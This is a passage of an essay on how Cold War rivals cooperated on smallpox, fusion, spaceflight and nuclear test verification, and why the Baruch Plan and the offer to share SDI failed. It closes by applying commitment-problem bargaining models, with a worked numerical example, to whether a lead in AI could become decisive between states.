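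The main problem was to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from nuclei, away from the walls of its container. Soviet physicists did this with a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils and a current through the plasma together create a twisted magnetic field. At a conference in Novosibirsk in August 1968, Lev Artsimovich and his colleagues reported that their T-3 tokamak had reached about ten million degrees and held its plasma much longer than existing theories predicted. Many Western physicists did not believe the temperature, because the Soviets had inferred it from the plasma's total energy, and a small number of extremely fast electrons could have made the rest look hotter than it was.

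Artsimovich invited a team from Culham, the British fusion laboratory, to measure the plasma's temperature with a laser technique in which the British were ahead. In 1969 the team took several tonnes of equipment to Moscow, fired a laser through the plasma and recorded the light that bounced off its electrons. Electrons moving towards the detector shift the light towards blue, and those moving away shift it towards red. Hotter electrons move faster, so they spread the light over a wider range of colours, whose width grows with the square root of the temperature. A few very fast electrons barely affect the result, because most of the light comes from the ordinary ones. The British measurements confirmed the Soviet claim, and the two groups published them together that November.

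The Soviets had let scientists from a rival bloc into an institute that also did military work, and had risked being proved wrong in public. In return they got recognition that they could not have won by repeating the claim themselves. They also soon lost their lead. Princeton University rebuilt its largest fusion machine as a tokamak within about a year, and by 1978 a later Princeton tokamak was several times hotter than T-3. Artsimovich probably would not have got permission for the visit if it had meant losing a lead in missiles.

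When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, they called for wider international cooperation on fusion. This led to ITER, an experimental tokamak under construction in southern France. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community began designing it in 1988. The United States left in the late 1990s and came back in 2003, the year China joined. The members contribute mostly by manufacturing parts, which gives each country's industry some experience of the technology but makes the machine harder to assemble. Bucknall and colleagues cite ITER as a case of rivals pooling resources that none wanted to spend alone. They also note that it is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. That delay is tolerable for an energy experiment, but safety work on a fast-moving technology might be useless by the time a project like this finished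 it.

### Apollo–Soyuz

On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the crews visited each other for two days. The United States was ahead in crewed flight, having landed astronauts on the Moon six times, although the Soviet Union had launched the first space station. Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had agreed to the flight at the Moscow summit of May 1972. The practical justification was rescue, since a crew in trouble could transfer to another country's spacecraft only if the two spacecraft could dock.

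Earlier docking systems had a probe on one craft and a socket on the other. American and Soviet engineers replaced these with a pair of matching rings, each with three guide plates, and either ring could actively capture the other. This design avoided an argument about which country would supply the passive half, and it limited how much technical information they had to share. They agreed on the shape, strength and movement of the surfaces that would touch, and each side built its own machinery behind them. The two rings worked together even though the American one used hydraulic shock absorbers and the Soviet one used an electromechanical system.

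The air inside the spacecraft was a harder problem. Apollo crews breathed pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, and Soyuz crews breathed ordinary air at full pressure. A cosmonaut who moved directly from Soyuz to Apollo risked the bends. Neither side had to redesign its whole spacecraft, because the Americans built an airlock to go between the two and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz to about two-thirds of normal, which let the crews cross more quickly.

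Critics in the United States complained that the Soviets would get American space technology for very little in return. NASA replied that the two sides were exchanging only what they needed to fly safely together. This was largely true of the hardware. But the critics also worried that the Soviets would learn how NASA planned tests and managed complicated projects, and Soviet engineers could observe some of that over three years of joint work. It is difficult to say how much they gained, because this kind of knowledge can't be identified by examining a machine. Another critic, Senator William Proxmire, doubted that Soviet spacecraft and ground control were safe enough for American astronauts.

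Safety concerns forced the Soviets to reveal information they usually kept secret. Three cosmonauts had died in 1971 when their Soyuz lost its air, and NASA wanted to know what had gone wrong. American astronauts also visited the launch site in Kazakhstan, which was normally closed to foreigners. The agencies discussed another joint flight, with the American shuttle and a Soviet space station, but the plan lapsed as relations worsened in the late 1970s. Twenty years after Apollo–Soyuz, the shuttle docked with the Russian station Mir using a mechanism developed from the 1975 design.

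### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty signed in 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation. Neither treaty had entered into force by the mid-1980s, when the Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably tested above the limit. The two sides disagreed on how to measure explosions on each other's territory.

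Analysts usually estimated the yield of a test, the energy of the explosion, from distant seismometers. Seismologists relate the yield *Y* to the magnitude *m* of the ground waves with the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*, where the constants *a* and *b* depend on the rock. Hot rock beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the older, colder rock beneath the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan. With typical values of 0.75 for *b* and 0.3 magnitude units for the difference between the sites, an analyst using the Nevada formula would overestimate the yield of a Soviet explosion by a factor of about 2.5. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 375. American agencies corrected for part of this effect, but many American seismologists thought the correction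 was too small and the accusations were mistaken.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which needs equipment at the test site. Technicians lower a long cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and send electrical pulses down the cable thousands of times a second. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and each pulse bounces back from the crushed point. The timing of the echoes shows how fast the shock wave is moving. An explosion eight times as powerful produces the same shock wave at twice the distance and after twice the time, so analysts can calculate the yield from these measurements if they know the properties of the rock. American officials claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within about 30 per cent, and the seismic method only to within a factor of two.

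Soviet officials argued that seismic monitoring was good enough and far less intrusive than CORRTEX. CORRTEX instruments sat a few metres from the bomb and might pick up signals that revealed something about its design. Some American critics also suspected that the Reagan administration had a political motive for favouring CORRTEX. The method works poorly for small explosions, so it could not help verify a complete test ban, which the Soviets wanted and Reagan opposed.

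At their Washington summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to try the methods side by side. American and Soviet teams both took measurements close to the Kearsarge test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another test near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and could compare the results with those from seismic stations. Seismic estimates of the Soviet explosion, corrected for the rock, came close to the on-site measurements, which supported the seismologists who had said the Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules that allowed both kinds of measurement for the larger tests, and the treaties came into force on 11 December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, in October, and the Americans, who had spent years securing the right to put cables in Kazakhstan, never used it under the treaty.

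### What the collaborations had in common

In all four, the two sides could do the work without handing over the knowledge that gave either of them a military advantage. The means varied a great deal:

| | Military value of the work | What limited disclosure | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smallpox** | Low for vaccine, high for the virus | Vaccine contains no smallpox virus | Soviet Union in vaccine supply, United States in money |
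| **Fusion** | Low after 1958 | Visitors needed access to one machine | Soviet Union in tokamaks, Britain in laser measurement |
| **Apollo–Soyuz** | Moderate | Common rings, separate machinery | United States in most areas |
| **Joint Verification Experiment** | Very high | Agreed measurements of a single explosion at each site | Neither, in weapons overall |

Rivals can cooperate even on dangerous subjects, as they did in the Joint Verification Experiment, which involved actual nuclear explosions. The experiment required much more negotiation than the smallpox campaign, and each government accepted the intrusion because it got the same access in return. Apollo–Soyuz depended on engineers separating the parts that had to match from those that could stay private. These cases give much less reason to expect cooperation where no such separation is possible, as with the environmental sensors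 in nuclear warheads.

The superpowers were roughly equal only in the sense that neither could hope to dominate the other by winning in vaccines or plasma physics. Within each project, one was often far ahead. The collaborations worked anyway because the side that was behind usually had something the other needed, such as a laser, money or a test site. We cannot learn from these four collaborations what happens when a state is behind in everything that matters to the project and the leader believes its advantage could become decisive.

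Leaders had to approve these projects, but their continued attention did not always help. Manela thinks the smallpox campaign succeeded partly because neither the White House nor the Kremlin took much interest after giving its initial support, so middle-ranking officials could solve problems without turning them into diplomatic disputes. CSIS also credits the officials' independence, along with the two countries' self-interest and the WHO's role as intermediary. Manela adds that the WHO could take credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. Public credit, by contrast, was much of the purpose of the space flight. The nuclear measurements needed leaders' support throughout, because no laboratory director could admit foreign technicians to a test site on his own authority.

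### Did contact improve relations, or follow them?

Many scientists believe that working together makes rival countries less hostile. Hotez (2017), in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, cites the Cold War record as a model for easing later tensions with Russia. A sceptic could argue from the dates that politicians first decided to improve relations and then looked for projects that would display the improvement. Zhdanov made his proposal after Stalin's death, when Khrushchev was already promoting peaceful coexistence with the West. Apollo–Soyuz came out of the same summit as the first agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms. ITER and the Joint Verification Experiment followed Gorbachev's rise to power.

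This explanation fits the space flight very well. The flight had no apparent effect on the next crisis, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan four years later. The explanation fits the smallpox campaign less well. Johnson backed the campaign in 1965, while American troops were fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam, partly because the war was making the United States unpopular. The British took their lasers to Moscow less than a year after Soviet tanks had entered Prague. Some cooperation can therefore happen while relations stay bad, as long as each government has its own reason to permit it.

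There is better evidence that contact changes what governments can do once relations have improved for other reasons. In 1986, two years before the official experiment, a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. This showed that Soviet officials would accept American instruments there, although Gorbachev's policy of openness had made the project possible. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories also met through the 1988 measurements, and they could build on those acquaintances in the 1990s, once the Soviet collapse had given Washington a reason to let them work together.

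We cannot tell from these four cases how large the effect is. They are famous because they worked, and nobody has a comparable list of the meetings and joint projects that led nowhere. The scientists who got on well may also have had governments that were already inclined to cooperate, in which case their friendships would have contributed little to the success. Decades of joint work did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022. They had, however, made ITER and the International Space Station, the successor to the shuttle's visits to Mir, hard to abandon, and Russia stayed in both after the invasion.

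## Two offers to share a decisive technology: the Baruch Plan and missile defence

Unlike a vaccine or a tokamak, the atomic bomb could give one superpower a decisive advantage, and many people believed that a shield against nuclear missiles could too. In 1946 the United States proposed to hand its atomic weapons and plants to an international authority, and in the 1980s President Reagan promised to share missile defences with the Soviet Union. The Soviet government refused both offers. Much of the argument was about which side would have to make itself vulnerable first.

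### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out an American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The group set out its plan in March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

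The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police atomic industries run by national governments. A government could accept inspection, build up a legal industry and then turn it to making weapons. The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and every plant capable of producing bomb material, while nations ran only the less dangerous facilities under licence. Cheating would then be easier to spot, because any dangerous plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would be alerted and could respond using the plants on theirs.

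The United States would give up its monopoly in stages, handing over first technical knowledge, then installations, then bomb material, and finally the weapons laboratories and the bombs. Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation at the commission, gives this order in *A forerunner of the NPT?*. The Authority's first task was to survey and control the world's uranium, so foreigners would have to enter the Soviet Union long before the United States handed over any bombs.

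The consultants thought the monopoly would end within five to twenty years whatever the United States did. In their chapter on the transition, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they estimated that sharing theoretical knowledge might save a rival about a year, or no time at all. They left the detailed timetable to diplomats because they thought it would determine whether nations accepted the plan, but not whether the plan worked once it was running. They also reassured American readers that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the bomb plants would still be in the United States, which a Soviet official could have found alarming.

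### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which draws lessons from the episode for technologies such as AI, reports that Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants. He left more of the mining to private companies and added punishment for violations.

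Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against a state. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the commission on 14 June, insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the atomic agreement. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. He also said that before a country gave up a winning weapon, "it must have more than words to reassure it". The United States would therefore stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how only once the controls were operating and the punishments were in place.

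The veto had been a Soviet condition for joining the UN, but most of the other members sided with the Americans. The clause would probably have made very little difference. The columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved. Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, so it was hard for him to drop it.

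Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order, putting disarmament first. His draft convention, printed in a Soviet collection on the Marxists Internet Archive, banned the production and use of atomic weapons. It required states to destroy their stocks within three months of its entry into force, and only the United States had any. Each state would have six months to pass laws punishing violators, so each government would police itself.

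In March 1947, Gromyko still wanted the bombs destroyed before anyone signed a treaty, according to a press dispatch in Papers Past, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. That June, however, he offered international inspection.

| Proposal | Early steps | When American bombs go | Who enforces the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946** | Survey and control of uranium | Last, on a negotiated timetable | An authority that owns the dangerous plants |
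| **Baruch, June 1946** | Survey and control of uranium | After controls and punishments are in force | The authority, with no veto on punishment |
| **Gromyko, June 1946** | Ban on making and using bombs | Within three months of the ban | Each state, under its own laws |
| **Gromyko, June 1947** | The same ban | As in 1946 | International inspectors, reporting to the Security Council |

The 1947 proposal gave inspectors access to any atomic mine or plant, and allowed special inspections if they suspected a violation. Controls on mines and plants would begin at the same time, so American factories would be inspected as soon as Soviet uranium mines were. But countries would keep their own plants, which the United States had ruled out from the start, and the United States would still have to give up its bombs early.

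### Who moves first

Each government was asking the other to give up what it relied on for protection. The United States was sending its soldiers home and counted on the bomb to hold back much larger Soviet forces in Europe. The Soviet Union had no bomb, and its best defence against an American atomic attack was that American planners did not know where its factories were. Baruch's plan would have let foreigners learn where they were while the Americans still had the bomb, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs while the Soviet Union was still closed to outsiders.

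In a July 1946 letter to Truman, which Zaidi and Dafoe quote, Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. The plan, he argued, asked it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could withdraw after the survey having given up almost nothing. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Truman demanded Wallace's resignation in September, after the letter became public, and Baruch called Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion".

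The two sacrifices also differed in how easily a government could reverse them. If Gromyko's plan had failed after the Americans destroyed their bombs, they would still have known how to build more. Once the Soviet Union had revealed where its mines were, it could not have made their locations secret again. This difference is an argument for letting the Americans go first, though Western forces in Germany would have been without the bomb's protection during the months of rebuilding.

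Smaller steps might have helped. In December 1945 the State Department had drafted a version of the plan in which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. But it is hard to decide how many bombs should be exchanged for a map of half the Soviet uranium deposits, and the two governments disagreed about what each concession was worth.

There was also little time to reach an agreement that inspectors could verify. Goldschmidt puts the American stock at about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen two years later. With so few, the United States could not have hidden a significant number from inspectors. Once the superpowers had thousands, inspectors could not be sure they had found them all.

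On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Baruch had pressed for the vote to force the Soviet government to take a clear position, and he resigned soon afterwards. Truman congratulated him and called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The vote had no practical effect, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

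### Was the 1946 offer sincere, and could another have worked?

Historians generally accept that the consultants meant what they wrote, but they disagree about Baruch's motives. Some attribute his changes to vanity, sympathy for private business, or fear of what the United States would lose if the Soviet Union cheated. Zaidi and Dafoe also cite the view that he designed the plan as propaganda, and they conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet side would take the blame. Congress had meanwhile passed an Atomic Energy Act that cut off even Britain, a partner in building the bomb, from American atomic information. Soviet leaders had good reason to doubt that the same Congress would share more with them.

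The Soviet leaders were not negotiating in good faith either. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals on this point, and within two days Stalin agreed to add international inspection. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted a coherent alternative that would deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly, and that he may never have thought agreement possible. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew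 Truman would not give up his.

Goldschmidt is more hopeful. He regarded the Soviet proposals of 1947 as a real concession, close to what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty twenty years later, and thought that a universal treaty of that kind in 1948 could have slowed or even prevented the arms race. He was present at the negotiations, and his view counts against the idea that the Soviet position never changed. But such a treaty would have required Stalin to stop developing a bomb. The first Soviet reactor had started up six days before the December vote, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

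Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. They suggest that success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or two sides equal in both atomic and conventional forces. They are probably right, although Soviet sources are thin and the case depends heavily on the intentions of Stalin, who was secretive. A better order of steps would have tested his intentions, even if it might not have produced a treaty. The United States could, for example, have stopped making bombs during the talks, but it never offered to and was asked why in *Pravda*.

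### Why a shield looked like a threat

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them to be based in orbit, that might one day destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had limited each superpower to very small defences on land and banned the testing of space-based ones. The treaty rested on the idea that neither side would attack if each was sure it could retaliate.

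A missile shield is most useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose the Soviet Union has 10,000 warheads and an American shield can stop 1,000. Against a full Soviet attack the shield is almost useless, since 9,000 warheads get through. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 9,000 warheads on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 1,000. A Soviet planner could not rely on American intentions to rule this out, and might have felt pressure to act before the shield was ready. Reagan acknowledged in his 1983 speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like an aggressive policy.

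His answer was to share the technology, because neither country would gain an advantage if both had a shield at the same time. At the Geneva summit in November 1985 he proposed that each country open its laboratories to the other's experts. In a letter to Gorbachev in July 1986 he proposed that until 1991 both sides do only the research and testing that the ABM Treaty permitted. After that, a side that wanted to deploy defences would have to propose a plan for sharing their benefits and abolishing ballistic missiles. If two years of talks on the plan failed, either side could deploy anyway, on six months' notice. The last step was the problem for the Soviet Union, because the country with the better technology could wait for the talks to fail and then deploy.

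### Reykjavik

Gorbachev came to Reykjavik on 11 October 1986 with a package of proposals for the two sides to halve their long-range nuclear weapons, remove their medium-range missiles from Europe and stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, testing space-based defences only in laboratories during that time. By the second afternoon he and Reagan were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Reagan accepted the ten years but wanted to test defences outside the laboratory and be free to deploy them afterwards. The summit ended without agreement on testing and deployment.

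According to notes taken by both delegations, which are now public, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the promise to share SDI seriously. He said that the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil equipment, machine tools or even dairy equipment, and that sharing SDI would be a second American revolution. Reagan replied that he would give up the programme if he thought the benefits could not be shared. He compared the shield to the gas masks that armies kept after they had banned poison gas. Gorbachev wondered why anyone would need the shield once the missiles were gone.

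Even if Reagan was sincere, the offer was weak. He would leave office in January 1989, years before there was anything to share, and could not be sure that his successors would keep the promise. Explaining how the shield worked would also have helped the Soviet Union defeat it, as with the advanced warhead locks.

Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan sincerely wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons and saw the shield as the way to do it. Frances FitzGerald's *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000) is far more sceptical about SDI, and traces much of it to domestic politics and Reagan's taste for a good story. The transcripts support Lettow's view of Reagan himself, who repeated the offer in private even when it wasn't helping him. The case for his government's sincerity is weaker. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser until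 1985, had hoped to trade the programme for cuts in Soviet missiles, and American export controls on far less advanced technology stayed in place throughout.

A deal was closer at Reykjavik than in 1946, because the dispute had narrowed to whether the Americans could test missile defences outside the laboratory. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least ten more years of research to judge whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. On that evidence, either Reagan or Gorbachev could have given way on testing without much loss or risk. Even if they had agreed, Congress and the American military would still have had to accept the abolition of weapons on which NATO's defence of Europe depended.

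### Why Gorbachev dropped the condition

In February 1987 Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from the rest of his package, and that December he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing them. In September 1989 his government also stopped making a treaty on long-range missiles conditional on an agreement about SDI.

Soviet scientists had been telling their leaders since 1983 that the Soviet Union could defeat a shield cheaply. A group under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov listed decoys, missiles that burned out before a laser could reach them, extra warheads, and small weapons to destroy the orbiting stations. It estimated that these would cost a few per cent of what the shield cost. The American negotiator Paul Nitze had said in 1985 that a defence was worth deploying only if adding to it cost less than overcoming it. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just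 released from internal exile, made the scientists' argument publicly in Moscow in February 1987 and urged Gorbachev to drop the link.

Gorbachev had heard this advice well before Reykjavik, so it cannot by itself explain why he changed course when he did. A week before the summit, according to notes kept by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, he warned colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. He seems to have feared the expense of competing more than the shield itself. After Reykjavik he knew that Reagan would not give up SDI, and that insisting on it was preventing the removal of American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in minutes. Congress was also cutting the programme's budget and restricting its tests. Pavel Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), uses Soviet documents to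 argue that SDI mostly complicated disarmament, and that the prospect of countermeasures helped Soviet leaders stop worrying about it.

The two countries signed the treaty on long-range missiles in July 1991, without a limit on SDI. The Soviet side said it might withdraw if the Americans left the ABM Treaty. The Americans left in 2002. Russia renounced a follow-up agreement that had never come into force, but stayed in the 1991 treaty until it expired in 2009.

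## Why a coming decisive lead makes promises hard to trust

Reagan could not bind his successors to share a missile shield, and Baruch could not guarantee that Congress would one day give up the bomb. Under each offer, the Soviet Union would have taken a risk immediately in return for something the United States would do later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to a conflict, but the deal fails because one of them will later gain the power and motive to break it.

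In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things both sides value and they could agree beforehand to roughly the settlement it would produce. One of his examples is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and this fear did not depend on expecting a Russian invasion. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which might have broken up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody would have believed the promise, because Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. He does not think this fear alone caused the First World War, but it made German leaders much more willing to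 risk war.

The leading state in AI could promise to share safety methods once it has them, to sell chips to its rival, or to use its best models only for defence. If the trailing state expects the lead to become decisive, it would have to rely on the leading state's goodwill for each promise, because it would no longer be able to resist if the leading state broke one.

### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, such as control over trade in a region, and the winner of a fight keeps all of it for good. Both value next year's prize at a fraction δ of this year's. A prize of 1 every year is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ), or 5 if δ is 0.8. The trailing state would win a fight today with probability *p*, but with probability *p* − Δ after the leading state's breakthrough next year. Fighting reduces its payoff by *c*, once.

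If the trailing state acts now, it can expect

*p*/(1 − δ) − *c*.

With δ = 0.8, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, this comes to 2.

If it waits, the leading state can try to buy it off. The most the leading state can hand over this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year it is stronger, and it will concede only enough to make the trailing state accept the terms instead of fighting. A fight would then be worth (*p* − Δ)/(1 − δ) − *c* to the trailing state, so that is all it will get, and because it comes a year later it counts for δ times as much. Waiting is therefore worth at most

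1 + δ[(*p* − Δ)/(1 − δ) − *c*].

The trailing state prefers to act now when the first expression is larger than the second. Collecting terms gives

δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − *p* + *c*(1 − δ).

The left side is the loss from the breakthrough, which takes away Δ of the prize every year, starting next year. On the right, 1 − *p* is what the trailing state gives up on average by fighting for this year's prize instead of accepting it as a gift. The last term is what it saves by delaying the cost of a fight for a year. With the numbers above, the condition is 4Δ > 0.6, so the trailing state will act if the breakthrough would cut its chance of winning from 50 per cent to less than 35 per cent.

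Both states would have been better off with a deal. Suppose Δ is 0.3 and they agree to split the prize equally forever. Each gets 2.5, compared with 2 from fighting now if a fight also reduces the leading state's payoff by 0.5. But the trailing state can foresee that after the breakthrough, fighting will be worth only 0.5 to it, so it would accept even if the leading state cut its share from a half to a tenth.

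The next table gives the smallest Δ that would make the trailing state act, for different values of δ and *c*, with *p* still at 0.5.

| Value of next year's prize (δ) | Cost of a fight (*c*) | Smallest Δ that justifies acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.175 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 or more | None |

Patience makes conflict more likely here, because a patient state cares more about the years in which it will be weak. The loss from a fight matters little until it reaches 1.5. A larger loss makes acting now less attractive, but it also weakens the trailing state's threat to fight next year, so waiting becomes less attractive too. This changes abruptly at 1.5, because acting now is then worth only 1, which the leading state can match by giving up the prize for one year.

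The damage from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of a year and a half of almost any prize, so on these assumptions no breakthrough would justify starting one. But the example also assumes that the worst outcome for a state is getting nothing. A government that expects occupation or destruction after the breakthrough faces something worse than that, and could rationally accept much greater losses to prevent it.

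Speed matters as well as size. If the trailing state loses the same 0.3 in three yearly steps of 0.1, no single step is large enough to make it act, because the leading state can compensate it each year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause behind several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately. Let *B* be the value of the whole prize over time, and let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the leading and trailing states could each secure by fighting. Bargaining fails when

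δ*M*₁(next year) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − *M*₁(now) − *M*₂(now).

The left side measures how much the leading state gains in strength, and the right side measures what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, the right side is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, and bargaining fails once Δ exceeds 0.35. This threshold is higher than Fearon's 0.15 because Fearon assumes that the leading state keeps everything peace saves, while Powell allows for a leading state that passes it all on to its rival. When Δ is between 0.15 and 0.35, peace depends on how much of those savings the leading state will pass on after its breakthrough.

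Powell also treats the losses from war as a share of everything at stake. If war destroys a tenth of it, a shift in power (Δ) of about 0.11 is enough to make very patient states fight. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough to make them fight.

Fearon mentions that the rising state can avoid this problem by giving away some of what makes it stronger, as European powers did when they let rivals take territory to match their own gains. But a concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell cites a later result of Fearon's that states can keep bargaining peacefully if each concession is small and changes their strength only slightly. For example, a leading state could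 sell its rival chips a few thousand at a time and stop if the rival misused them. A copy of its best model would transfer much of the advantage at once, and the leading state could never take it back.

### When the breakthrough is uncertain or hidden

In the example, everyone knows that the breakthrough will come next year and what it will do. Suppose instead that there is a probability *q* that it comes and leaves the trailing state with nothing, and that otherwise nothing changes. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.8 × (1 − *q*) × 2, or 2.6 − 1.6*q*, and acting is still worth 2, so the trailing state should act only if *q* is above 0.375. A planner who sees a 60 per cent chance of a breakthrough, and an even chance that it would be decisive, should put *q* at 0.3 and wait. Uncertainty therefore favours peace as long as the trailing state can still act later, but the danger grows when it believes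 that this is its last chance.

Secrecy takes away that reassurance. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, so a rival can deter them. If the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of a preventive war stops it and there is peace. If a state can hide the investment, it may try to finish before anyone notices. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find a similar problem in a race model, where a mutual slowdown between companies is harder to sustain if they can hide new capabilities for a time. A rival government fears a company's unreleased AI models most, and it has to guess what they can do.

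A state often can't correct a rival's guess about its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Fearon treats such private information as a cause of war separate from the difficulty of trusting promises, though the two can reinforce each other. A laboratory that has achieved less than its rivals fear would have the same difficulty proving it, since it would have to open its systems to people who want to copy them.

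### Could AI give a decisive advantage?

A country might gain a decisive advantage by automating AI research. Each generation of AI could then build the next one faster, and the first country to reach this point could run vast numbers of copies of its best model. The result might be artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the arguments and quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely unless countries collectively agree to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

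To dominate China or Russia outright, the United States would have to use this research to get round their nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that AI could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon himself is sceptical. In a 2025 RAND essay that Rendall and colleagues cite, he argues that other states could thwart such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He and other sceptics also point out that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production.

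The arithmetic of nuclear deterrence supports him. If an American first strike and a missile shield together stopped 99 per cent of China's roughly 600 warheads, about six would get through. An American president would also have to trust the 99 per cent figure without having tested the system against a real attack.

Another objection is that spies could steal the winning model, which would make any advantage short-lived. This seems weaker, because a country with a stolen model still needs chips to run it, and China has far fewer than the United States. Even with the same model, the two countries could have very different numbers of automated researchers.

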